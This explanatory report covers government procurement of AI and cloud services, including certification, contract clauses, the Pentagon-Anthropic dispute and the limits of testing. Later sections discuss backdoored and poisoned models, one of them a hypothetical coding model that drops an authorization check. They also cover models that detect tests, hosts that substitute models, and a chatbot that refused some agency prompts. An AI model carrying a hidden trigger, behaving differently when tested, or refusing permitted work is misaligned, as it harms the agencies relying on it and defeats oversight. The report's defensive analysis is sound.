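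Officials assess a service on eight objectives: strategy, law, data and AI, operations, supply chain, technology, security, and the environment. According to the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, a service's overall level is the lowest it reaches on any objective, so a service with seven SEAL-4 results and one SEAL-1 is rated SEAL-1. The buyer sets a minimum level, which was SEAL-2 in the Commission's own tender, and rejects bids below it. It then compares the remaining bids by a weighted score.

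The score lets a bidder offset weakness in one area with strength in others. The *Cloud Sovereignty Score Calculator*, an independent website based on the framework, weights the supply chain at 20% and legal exposure at 10%. A bidder that earns 40% of the points for legal exposure and 90% for everything else therefore scores 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 90 = 85. A bidder that earns 80% throughout scores 80 and ranks lower, although it is better protected from foreign courts. The minimum level limits such trade-offs but does not rule them out. In the Commission's guidance, complete insulation from non-EU law begins only at SEAL-3, so a bid could win at SEAL-2 with some of the exposure that Carniaux described.

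The framework is more useful for assessing the risk that a vendor withdraws its service. It includes questions about whether a provider could keep running if a foreign supplier cut it off, which is roughly what happened to foreign users of two Anthropic models in June 2026. Officials also consider how far Europeans develop, train, host and govern the AI models. These questions measure dependence, so a European model with a backdoor could get full marks.

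The Commission acknowledges that SEAL-4 is out of reach for now because Europe depends on foreign chips and other hardware. It also acknowledges relying heavily on bidders' descriptions of themselves, which took its officials considerable effort to evaluate.

### How well certificates have predicted security

A direct test of certification would compare how often intruders break into certified and uncertified services. The result would be hard to interpret, because certified services hold more valuable data and probably attract more skilled attackers. Most public evidence comes from investigations and audits of particular services, and some of it is discouraging.

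The most detailed case is Microsoft's GCC High, a package of cloud services for sensitive government data. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported in March 2026 that FedRAMP's reviewers had asked Microsoft in 2020 for diagrams showing where data is encrypted as it moves between servers. The reviewers never got the detail they wanted, and FedRAMP ended the process in October 2023 after 480 hours of review. A new team tried again in 2024, got through only two of the package's many services, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

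FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway, on 26 December 2024, and warned agencies about unknown risks. A major reason was that several agencies already used it. That reason would have applied equally to a secure product and an insecure one, so a buyer could learn almost nothing from the authorization. Microsoft says that it provided comprehensive documentation and fixed problems where possible, and its representative complained that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams. The case was also unusual, because Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail, according to former reviewers who spoke to ProPublica.

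A more general weakness is that the provider chooses and pays the firm that assesses it. A former reviewer told ProPublica that two firms Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos, privately admitted that they could not get the information they needed for a proper assessment. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and GSA, which runs FedRAMP, sees no inherent conflict of interest. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to pass on privately any criticism they did not want to put in their reports, which suggests that it did not entirely trust the reports.

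Another Microsoft case involved both certification and location. In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that for nearly a decade Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. The department required people who handled its sensitive data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents, so Microsoft hired "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who entered the engineers' commands for them. One advertisement for the job offered pay from $18 an hour. Many escorts could not tell what the commands did. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one said.

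Microsoft is an American company with a FedRAMP authorization, and the engineers worked remotely, so checking its ownership, certificates and server locations would not have revealed the arrangement. The company said it had disclosed its use of escorts. ProPublica later obtained a 125-page security plan from February 2025 that the Pentagon's technology agency had accepted. The plan mentioned escorts for "non-screened personnel" but not that some of those people were foreigners working in China.

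There is no public evidence that any of these engineers attacked the systems. Microsoft stopped using China-based staff for this work after the first report, and in September 2025 the Pentagon banned all its cloud vendors from doing so, according to ProPublica.

Monitoring after certification is also patchy. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) examined two cloud systems at each of four agencies and found that the agencies fully carried out continuous monitoring for only three of the eight. Most had a plan, but they did not always review the security reports that providers sent. GAO recommended that the Department of Veterans Affairs start collecting and reviewing audit logs for both of its systems. Eight systems are too few to represent the whole government, and GAO did not measure whether poor monitoring had led to breaches.

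These findings are a problem for FedRAMP because it leaves the final judgment to the agencies. GSA told ProPublica that the programme's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide. FedRAMP has about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, so it could hardly investigate every service in depth. If agencies do not read the information either, the government is relying mostly on the provider and the assessor the provider pays.

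The 20x route may improve matters, because automated checks can run every day and directly measuring which connections use encryption would be more informative than arguing about diagrams. But providers build many of the checks themselves, and a check covers only what its designer thought to measure. An automated encryption test, for example, would not have revealed the engineers in China.

### The case for certificates

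Certificates are still useful. Most of the controls they cover address ordinary failures, such as weak passwords, unpatched software and former employees who can still log in. A small agency could not check these controls for every service it uses, and a hundred agencies repeating the same work would be wasteful. The prospect of even a mediocre review probably leads some providers to fix problems before they apply.

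For AI services, the controls protect the prompts and documents that officials share with a model. They also make it harder for an intruder or a disgruntled employee to tamper with its weights, because the provider has to restrict access and record changes.

Certification also makes vendors and their employees accountable. *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) reports that FedRAMP holds providers responsible for everything in their security packages, even what a consultant wrote, and now requires notice of some incidents within as little as 15 minutes. False statements can lead to prosecution. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee, alleging that she misled agencies about a cloud platform's security and hid its deficiencies from assessors. She has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged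 the company, which says it reported the matter itself. The threat of prosecution may deter a vendor from lying about its encryption, but not from unknowingly selling a model with a backdoor.

### A backdoored model in a certified data centre

Suppose an American developer publishes an open-weight model for writing code, not having noticed that someone poisoned its training data. The model writes good code unless a request mentions a certain government payment system. Then it leaves out the check that a user is allowed to change a bank account number. A contractor downloads the weights, installs them in a FedRAMP-certified data centre in Ohio and offers the model to the agency that runs the payment system.

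| Check | What the assessor finds | Why the backdoor gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Access and encryption | Only authorized staff can log in, and the service encrypts their prompts | Authorized staff set off the trigger themselves in normal work |
| Integrity of files | The weights match the developer's published copy exactly | The published copy already contains the backdoor |
| Known vulnerabilities | No alerts about the model or the software that runs it | Nobody has discovered the backdoor, so nobody has reported it |
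| Network traffic and logs | No unexpected connections, and a full record of requests | The model sends nothing out, and the requests look ordinary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The contractor has an AI policy, a list of risks and regular audits | The process is sound, but it did not uncover this fault |
| Data location | All data stays in Ohio, with an American company | The harm does not require data to leave |

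Every assessor in this example did an honest job. The integrity check would have detected any change to the weights after the developer published them, and the network restrictions would stop a different backdoor that tried to send files abroad. But this backdoor does its damage through code that the agency's own programmers copy into the payment system. A careful programmer might notice the missing step when reviewing the code, but none of the checks in the table requires that review.

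## Contract terms and what vendors say about their own models

Officials can also ask the vendor how a model behaves and write the answers into the contract. US agencies must now do this when they buy a language model. The resulting documents describe the model and set out some of the vendor's obligations to the agency.

### What agencies must ask for

Vought's December 2025 memorandum, M-26-04, implements the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed that July. It sets two principles for language models. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool and bars its developer from deliberately building partisan judgments into its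 answers, unless the user asks for them, as a speechwriter might, or can readily see them.

Agencies must write these principles into every new contract for a language model. Where practicable, they should also add them to existing contracts, and do so before extending those contracts. They must also ask about models built into other software. The memorandum does not apply to national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise.

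Agencies must request four things from every vendor:

- an acceptable use policy, which says what customers may and may not do with the model;
- a model, system or data card, a summary that often covers training, known risks and test scores;
- tutorials, guides or similar help for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

The large developers already publish most of this, so meeting the minimum takes them little effort and gives an agency little information it could not have found on the web. The memorandum also does not specify what a card must contain.

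An agency can ask for more information if the planned use calls for it, for example when the public will talk to the model directly. It can ask what the developer did during training to keep answers factual, what instructions the system prompt contains for handling uncertain information, and which outputs the filters block. It can also ask whether any training took place outside the United States, and whether the developer changed the model to satisfy another government's rules. It can request the results and methods of the vendor's bias tests. In one common test, the vendor compares the model's answers to paired prompts on political topics. A vendor that did not develop the model may have to disclose what it added, such as fine-tuning or filters.

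Some of these answers would help with other risks. A list of the countries where training took place, for instance, gives a little information about a model's provenance. But Vought told agencies to limit their extra questions to matters directly relevant to the two principles, so an official who wants to ask about poisoned data or resistance to hijacking will need some other authority to do so.

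The memorandum also advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. The advice is reasonable because the weights are a developer's most valuable secret, every extra copy gives thieves another target, and most agencies have nobody who could examine them. But some searches for planted behaviour require white-box access, so an agency that follows the advice has to rely on the model's outputs or on somebody else's inspection.

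Agencies should state in the contract that the requirements are material to eligibility and payment. An agency can then terminate the contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

### The GSA clause

GSA has drafted a standard contract clause that covers more than slanted answers. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out on 6 March and covered AI in general. It would have favored American AI systems and overridden vendors' commercial terms, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). After strong objections from industry, GSA published a second draft on 17 June. This draft dealt with government data in large language models, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026).

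Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists several concessions in the June draft. Vendors could keep trade secrets out of the documentation they owed, and the government had to give them written notice and a chance to fix a problem before terminating for cause. Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had complaints, some of them about the "unbiased AI principles" that GSA took from the White House (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

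GSA changed the text again before the clause took effect on 19 October. The table shows some of the differences that Will reported.

| Subject | June draft | Clause in force |
|---|---|---|
| AI that a contractor uses only internally | Covered in some cases | Not covered, unless the contracting officer says otherwise |
| Political slant | No embedding of "partisan or ideological judgments" | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model factual and objective |
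| Suspending use of the model | Until the vendor has dealt with performance problems | At any time |
| Checking other companies involved | "Due diligence" on developers, operators, integrators and service providers | "Best efforts" to vet AI subcontractors |

The clause is currently a deviation from GSA's ordinary purchasing rules, so GSA could issue it without formal rulemaking and can withdraw it just as easily. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts.

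The clause lets companies that provide hosting, technical support, security or maintenance see government data only as far as the contract requires. It also defines "government usage context" as information that exists because the government used AI and that reveals how the government works. For example, a log showing that one embassy sent 300 questions about the same port in a week could be revealing even if it left out their text.

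The most useful new duty requires a contractor to report, within seven calendar days, any "material change that materially increases" bias, weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes answers worse or less truthful. FedRAMP certification does not track such changes.

The duty has weaknesses. The contractor judges what is material, and a contractor that does not test a new version will not notice that its guardrails are weaker. Seven days is also a long time if an agency's helpline answers thousands of people a day. In the wording Will quotes, the duty covers only changes, so this part of the clause may not oblige anybody to tell the agency if a developer discovers that its model has contained a backdoor from the beginning.

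The government also reserves the right to run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses. This right goes well beyond M-26-04, because an agency could use it to test for hijacking or insecure code. It is useful only if the tests are good, and many agencies will need help from specialists such as CAISI, the US government's model-testing body.

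### When a promise is evidence

A vendor's promise is evidence only if vendors with bad products are less likely to make it. This depends on how likely the agency is to discover a false promise and how much discovery would cost the vendor. Suppose a vendor secretly trains its models on customers' prompts. It could earn $3 million from a contract that forbids this, but would lose $10 million in damages and other business if the agency found out. With a 5% chance of discovery, the expected loss is 0.05 × $10 million = $500,000, so a dishonest vendor would sign. Signing stops being profitable once the chance of discovery passes 30%. In general, if a vendor gains *g* by signing falsely, loses *L* if caught, and is caught with probability *d*, signing falsely is profitable only when *g* is greater than *dL*.

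The vendor also has to know whether its promise is true. A vendor that had unknowingly bought a backdoored model would promise in good faith that the model was clean, and a hostile vendor would promise the same because it did not expect to be caught.

| Promise | How an agency could discover a breach | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Only named staff can read the agency's prompts | Access logs and audits | Fairly good |
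| The model answers 95% of benefits questions correctly | Testing it on the agency's own questions | Good |
| The vendor will report any weakening of safeguards | Repeating the same tests every month | Good if the agency does this |
| The developer made reasonable efforts to keep the model factual | Reading the developer's internal records | Weak |
| The model has no hidden behaviour | No reliable method | Very weak |

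GSA's move to "reasonable efforts" is understandable, since no honest developer can guarantee that a language model will always be truthful. But a test can show that the model's answers are false without showing that the developer's efforts were unreasonable. The government's new powers strengthen its position. The right to test raises the chance that problems will be discovered, even for agencies that rarely use it, because the vendor does not know which agencies will test. The right to suspend use at any time makes discovery more damaging to the vendor.

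The clause also caps the contractor's liability for the cost of removing the model at 25% of the order's value if the government terminates the order for cause. The cap would be $100,000 on a $400,000 order and about 12 cents on one of the $0.47 Gemini deals. A large vendor probably worries more about losing the rest of its federal business than about this liability.

A vendor's promise can be worth having even if it is weak evidence. It may help an agency recover money later, and a vendor's refusal to make an easy promise is informative.

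### What vendors disclose about themselves

Many US cities and counties ask vendors to describe their products on a form called the AI FactSheet. The GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments, designed the form, which has 23 open-ended questions about topics such as training data, performance and intended use. More than 300 public bodies have used it. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a buyer can learn from the answers.

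The researchers collected 39 completed FactSheets. Two of them independently scored each one with a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, and settled disagreements by discussion. The rubric gives 1 for minimal disclosure, 2 for partial and 3 for substantive. The researchers also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, for about 20 hours in total.

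Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 getting full marks. They did much worse on training data and performance, the questions that matter most for trust. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods" or "tens of thousands of images". On performance, 21 gave no results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which a buyer cannot interpret without knowing what the questions were. No vendor reported results on a public dataset, so buyers could not compare products.

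The interviews help explain this. Vendors knew the coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable registry, and several treated the forms as advertising, including one that wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Vendors also worried about legal risk and about giving information to competitors. The coalition mainly checks whether a form is complete, so a vendor risks little by giving a vague answer. Some officials did not want technical detail anyway, and one said what mattered was how the product solved the problem. Agencies often relied instead on security certificates as a sign of quality.

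A blank answer is poor evidence against a vendor. When more than half of vendors report no performance results, vendors with good products must often be among them. A specific answer is more useful because the agency can check it. Kuehnert and colleagues see the forms as a way to start a conversation. One official described a vendor that answered more openly because it knew the questions were not a "gotcha".

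The study is a limited guide to federal buying. The researchers scored how much vendors disclosed without checking whether it was true, so a detailed but false disclosure could have scored well. They were also volunteers in the coalition and worked with its leaders. The vendors they interviewed had at most 200 employees and mostly sold finished applications, whereas the largest developers publish system cards that can run to more than a hundred pages. Vendors may also disclose more in a confidential bid than on a public form. Still, governments commonly buy from small companies that build their products on another developer's model, and M-26-04 calls for much the same sort of document from them.

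### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic centred on the acceptable use policy, the first document on M-26-04's list. Until then the company had passed the usual checks. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), it was American, its models had FedRAMP authorization at the High level, and the Pentagon had granted it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its policy for military customers permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

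In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

On 24 February 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. Otherwise, he said, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that it is essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth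 announced the supply chain risk designation, which he formalized on 3 March under two laws.

The Pentagon set out its reasons in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations. Michael wrote that the military would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors, and that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He also wrote that the company wanted a role in approving operational decisions and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) mentions press reports that the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January.

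The broader argument is that an army cannot make plans that depend on a supplier that may refuse. Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's policies, wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) of the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). There was a mild precedent in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although Anthropic worked with the government to fix this.

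Anthropic replied that its restrictions existed only in the contract. It had no control over copies of Claude on military systems and could not see the Pentagon's prompts. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new version before approving it. The company said it had never objected to a particular military operation and had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

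### Two rulings under two laws

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down the designation under the older law, which covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system. She read this as referring to covert acts, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. By then the government had backed away from the claim that the company had a backdoor into deployed models. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic to supply sound updates.

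Lin did not believe the fear of sabotage was genuine. The day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and written, "I think we are very close here." Officials later discussed how to use Anthropic's Mythos model for sensitive work. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and she also blocked the government-wide ban on its products.

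On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two judges to one. It rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, the same law that DHS used against DeepSeek. That law has broader wording, covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, and the majority held that the person needs no bad motive. They accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes their concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

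The majority thought the lack of a kill switch did not settle the matter, because the Pentagon will need new versions of Claude and cannot keep using old ones "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she thought "manipulate" referred to deceptive acts and did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions.

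Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, it complained that the ruling gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, and the second designation stands for now. Morse (2026) judged that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree to a rehearing.

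Other parts of the government have kept buying Claude. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) found that the Federal Communications Commission had ordered it in May and July, and an Energy Department official said that "everybody wants" it.

### What a vendor's restrictions reveal

A company that secretly planned to sabotage the Pentagon would have had little reason to refuse "all lawful uses", because signing would have kept its model on military networks. Anthropic's open refusal is therefore, if anything, slight evidence against planted behaviour. It is much better evidence that a future version of Claude might decline work the Pentagon wants done, which a military customer has good reason to care about. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could have chosen another vendor, but the designation also kept Claude out of what other contractors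 supply to the Pentagon.

Every developer that trains new versions of its model can alter it, so this power does not distinguish Anthropic from its competitors. Lin made a similar point about defence suppliers in general, many of which could slip unwanted functions into an update. If this power alone were the risk, the Pentagon would have to exclude every developer or insist on training its own models. The majority's argument makes more sense if the risk comes from the power combined with Anthropic's declared willingness to set limits.

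Others saw the same limits as a sign of responsibility. Employees of OpenAI and Google, which compete with Anthropic, filed a brief on its side, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former national security officials later urged the full court to rehear the case. When a developer knows where its model is unreliable and says so at the risk of losing $200 million, that risk makes the statement fairly credible to buyers. But the statement is about those two uses and does not establish that Claude is free of backdoors or gives accurate answers. A public stand can also be good marketing, as Michael complained.

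The government's documents are hard to reconcile. GSA published its first draft clause a week after the break with Anthropic, and the final version requires contractors to report any change that weakens a model's guardrails. In his memorandum, Michael treats the vendor's limits as the threat. A buyer could consistently want strong guardrails that only it can loosen, but a vendor doesn't have much reason to be frank about its model's limits if that may get it excluded. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Vendors that draw this lesson will probably write vaguer policies and promise more than they know they can deliver, and agencies will then learn less from the documents that M-26-04 tells them to collect.

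## What testing can and cannot establish in principle

GSA's clause gives an agency that doubts a vendor's documents the right to test the model itself. If the agency sends a benefits chatbot 3,000 questions, checks every answer and finds no mistakes, it can conclude that the chatbot probably makes few mistakes, but not that it makes none.

### How much a clean test rules out

Let *r* be the share of questions on which the model fails. If the agency draws its questions independently and at random, the model passes each one with probability 1 − *r*, and passes all *n* of them with probability (1 − *r*)^*n*. By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would give such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left standing solves (1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.05, so

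*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For more than about 30 questions, this is very close to 3/*n*.

| Questions without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day this allows, at a million questions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | about 30,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 300,000 | about 0.001% | about 10 |
| 3,000,000 | about 0.0001% | about 1 |

A model may make no mistakes at all, but an agency that wants to rule out more than one wrong answer a day has to check about three days' worth of answers without finding any. It would need software to do the checking, and the software makes mistakes too. If the software misses half of the wrong answers, the highest failure rate that the check can't rule out doubles.

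Rewording the same questions adds little evidence. A test of 100 questions, each in 30 versions, has 3,000 prompts, but the model may get all 30 versions of a question right or all 30 wrong. In the worst case, the test provides no more evidence than 100 questions would, and a model that passes every prompt could still have a failure rate of 3%.

### Inputs that the test never contains

The limit applies only to questions like those in the test. If the agency took its questions from last year's helpline records, it has learned little about how the chatbot will handle a benefit that Congress creates next year.

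A backdoor is the extreme case. The coding model in the Ohio example leaves out a security check only when a request mentions a certain payment system. If no test request mentions that system, the model passes whether the agency runs 3,000 requests or 3 billion. In the terms used earlier, *p* equals *q*, so the agency learns nothing about the backdoor.

An agency might guess this trigger by testing with the names of its own systems, but an attacker can choose one that is harder to guess. There are 36^8, or about 2.8 trillion, strings of eight letters and digits, and trying them all at a million a day would take about 7,700 years.

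A backdoor trigger does harm only once someone gets it into the model's input, which is easy when members of the public write that input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that buys a model for deciding on loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on a sample of applications, but the seller may have built it to approve any application in which the last few digits of the loan amount are changed in a secret way. The seller could then charge applicants for the right digits.

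Testing is also limited if the model can recognize a test and behave differently during it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that more tests of the same recognizable kind cannot then settle whether the model is sound. The paper recommends examining the model's internal activity as well. An agency can also make its tests look more like real work, although it may be hard to know whether the model still recognizes them.

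### The undetectability theorem

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some backdoors no practical test will work, even one cleverer than asking random questions. They studied classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories such as "approve" and "refuse". The seller trains the classifier and keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can change any input slightly to get the answer they want.

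A backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient method can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing would. An efficient method is, roughly, one whose running time stays manageable as models get larger, so someone with unlimited time might still be able to find the backdoor.

The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. Nobody has proved this, but modern cryptography relies on similar assumptions. The results depend on what the examiner can see.

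| | Black-box access | White-box access |
|---|---|---|
| What the examiner has | The model's answers to any inputs the examiner chooses | The weights and the training data as well |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two simple types of network with one hidden layer |
| Assumption | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse | Certain problems about grids of points, or about faint patterns in noisy data, are hard |
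| Result | The examiner cannot find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original | The examiner cannot tell whether the model has a backdoor |

The black-box result matters more for procurement, because agencies usually seem to have only black-box access. A hostile vendor could in principle give a hosted model a backdoor that no amount of querying would reveal. Someone who can read the weights may be able to see this backdoor, since Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it there.

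In the white-box case, the seller can follow the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers that the procedure uses. An auditor who checked the data and the code but not the random numbers would find nothing wrong.

### How far the theorem applies

The white-box result covers networks far simpler than a language model, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) calls it a proof of concept. The paper also points out that one of the two versions has a weakness, because someone without the key can manipulate the model even more effectively than the person who has it.

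Their own result covers networks with many layers, and even unlimited computing power would hardly help an examiner detect the backdoor. However, the networks must meet three conditions, one of which is a first layer of random numbers that training never changes. Language models don't normally have such a layer. The key here instead lets its holder make two very different inputs look almost the same to the model. That could help someone slip a forbidden item past a filter, but it does not let them choose any answer they like.

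*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box undetectability to language models. It relies on scrambling programs so that nobody can work out how they function, a method Bogdanov and colleagues consider far from practical. In this scheme, even models without a backdoor must contain scrambled programs, and a buyer could reasonably refuse any model that does.

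Real attackers may not use the theorem's methods, since they only need a backdoor that passes the tests the buyer runs. Someone who slips poisoned examples into another company's training data cannot use these methods, which require control over the training or the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues think that such poisoning probably leaves detectable traces. The theorem therefore applies mainly to hostile developers and well-placed insiders. Scanners may still catch other attackers, and later experiments have tested this with planted backdoors.

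### Removing a backdoor without finding it

It may be possible to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

The simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts but gets 15% of sums wrong. To find 348 + 271, a user picks a random number, say 112, asks the program for 348 + 112 and 271 − 112, and then asks it to add the two answers, 460 + 159 = 619. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common result. An attacker who had corrupted the answer to 348 + 271 would gain nothing, because the user never asks for that sum directly.

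The method relies on random questions mostly missing the small share of inputs that a model with good average accuracy gets wrong. The hard part is working out the answer to one question from the answers to others. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this is possible when the correct answers nearly follow certain simple mathematical patterns, such as a straight-line relationship. They call their evidence preliminary. A tax agency might be able to use the method on a simple scoring model, but nobody has an equivalent for a model that drafts legal advice.

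There is probably no general defence against backdoors. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) proves that defence is impossible for types of model rich enough for their computations to be hidden. Large neural networks may well be that rich. Fine-tuning a suspect model does not reliably remove a backdoor either, since the 2022 paper describes backdoors that survive further training.

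### Checking that the delivered model is the tested one

Even a perfect test is useful only if the agency receives the model that the testers examined. This is easy to check for downloaded weights. The testers run the file through a standard formula to produce a short code, called a checksum, which they publish. The agency runs its copy through the same formula and compares the codes. If anyone has changed even one weight, the codes will almost certainly differ.

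A matching checksum of a model's weights does not rule out changes to the system prompt, the filters or the software that runs the model. In 2025 someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, three times. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third.

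When a vendor hosts its own model, the agency has no model file to check. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documents and services of nine developers that host their own models. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one in the safety report. Only Anthropic named the exact version it had tested, and some of its figures were the highest from several internal versions. One person did the scoring, though a co-author then checked the evidence.

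A model's name does not reliably identify its version. Over nineteen months, DeepSeek served ten documented releases under the name "deepseek-chat". The same model can also behave differently on different hosts. Microsoft's Azure runs OpenAI's models with a content filter that OpenAI's own service does not have, so test results from one service may not apply to the other.

Replicate, a hosting company, makes closer tracking possible by labeling each version with a code calculated from its contents and keeping old versions available, although a customer still has to trust Replicate to run the version it names. Contracts can also hinder checking. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers had terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way.

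### Statistical checks on hosted models

Some hosts have a financial motive to substitute a smaller model, because it costs less to run. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines 17 unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and reports signs of substitution at some of them. Government resellers are probably less likely to cheat, because they could lose their contracts.

Asking a model for its name is not a useful check. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) usually managed to hide the identity of several models by telling them in the system prompt that they were Meta's Llama. They also trained software to distinguish the text of full models from that of compressed copies, which are cheaper to run, but it did no better than chance. A dishonest host could also recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

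Checks work better when the host reveals more than text. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and some hosts share the highest probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour, asked for one token in reply, and looked for lasting shifts in the probabilities. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes at seven hosts, 34 of them to open-weight models, which is a little under one change per model per year. No host confirmed a particular change, but Nebius told the researchers that it makes changes regularly.

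In laboratory trials on small models, this method detected even a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, and it would cost about $0.14 a year per model. It might therefore detect an added backdoor even if the tester doesn't know the trigger. But it cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and it is worse at detecting a lighter form of fine-tuning. Only 23% of the reachable services on one large marketplace share the probabilities it needs. It also uses the model running on the first day as its baseline, so it would miss a backdoor that was already there.

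A newer method needs only text from the host. With *API-TAIL* (2026), the tester runs a trusted copy of the advertised model and measures how unlikely that copy would be to give each of the host's answers. The method allows for ordinary differences in settings and counts the answers that still look out of place. In 13 of 16 trials, 200 requests gave it at least a 69% chance of detecting a host that took 10% of its answers from a substitute model. It wrongly flagged honest hosts at most 6.9% of the time. In one trial, the substitute was an older release of the same model, and the method almost never detected it. The tester needs the model's weights, so an agency could use the method on Qwen but not on Claude unless Anthropic supplied a copy.

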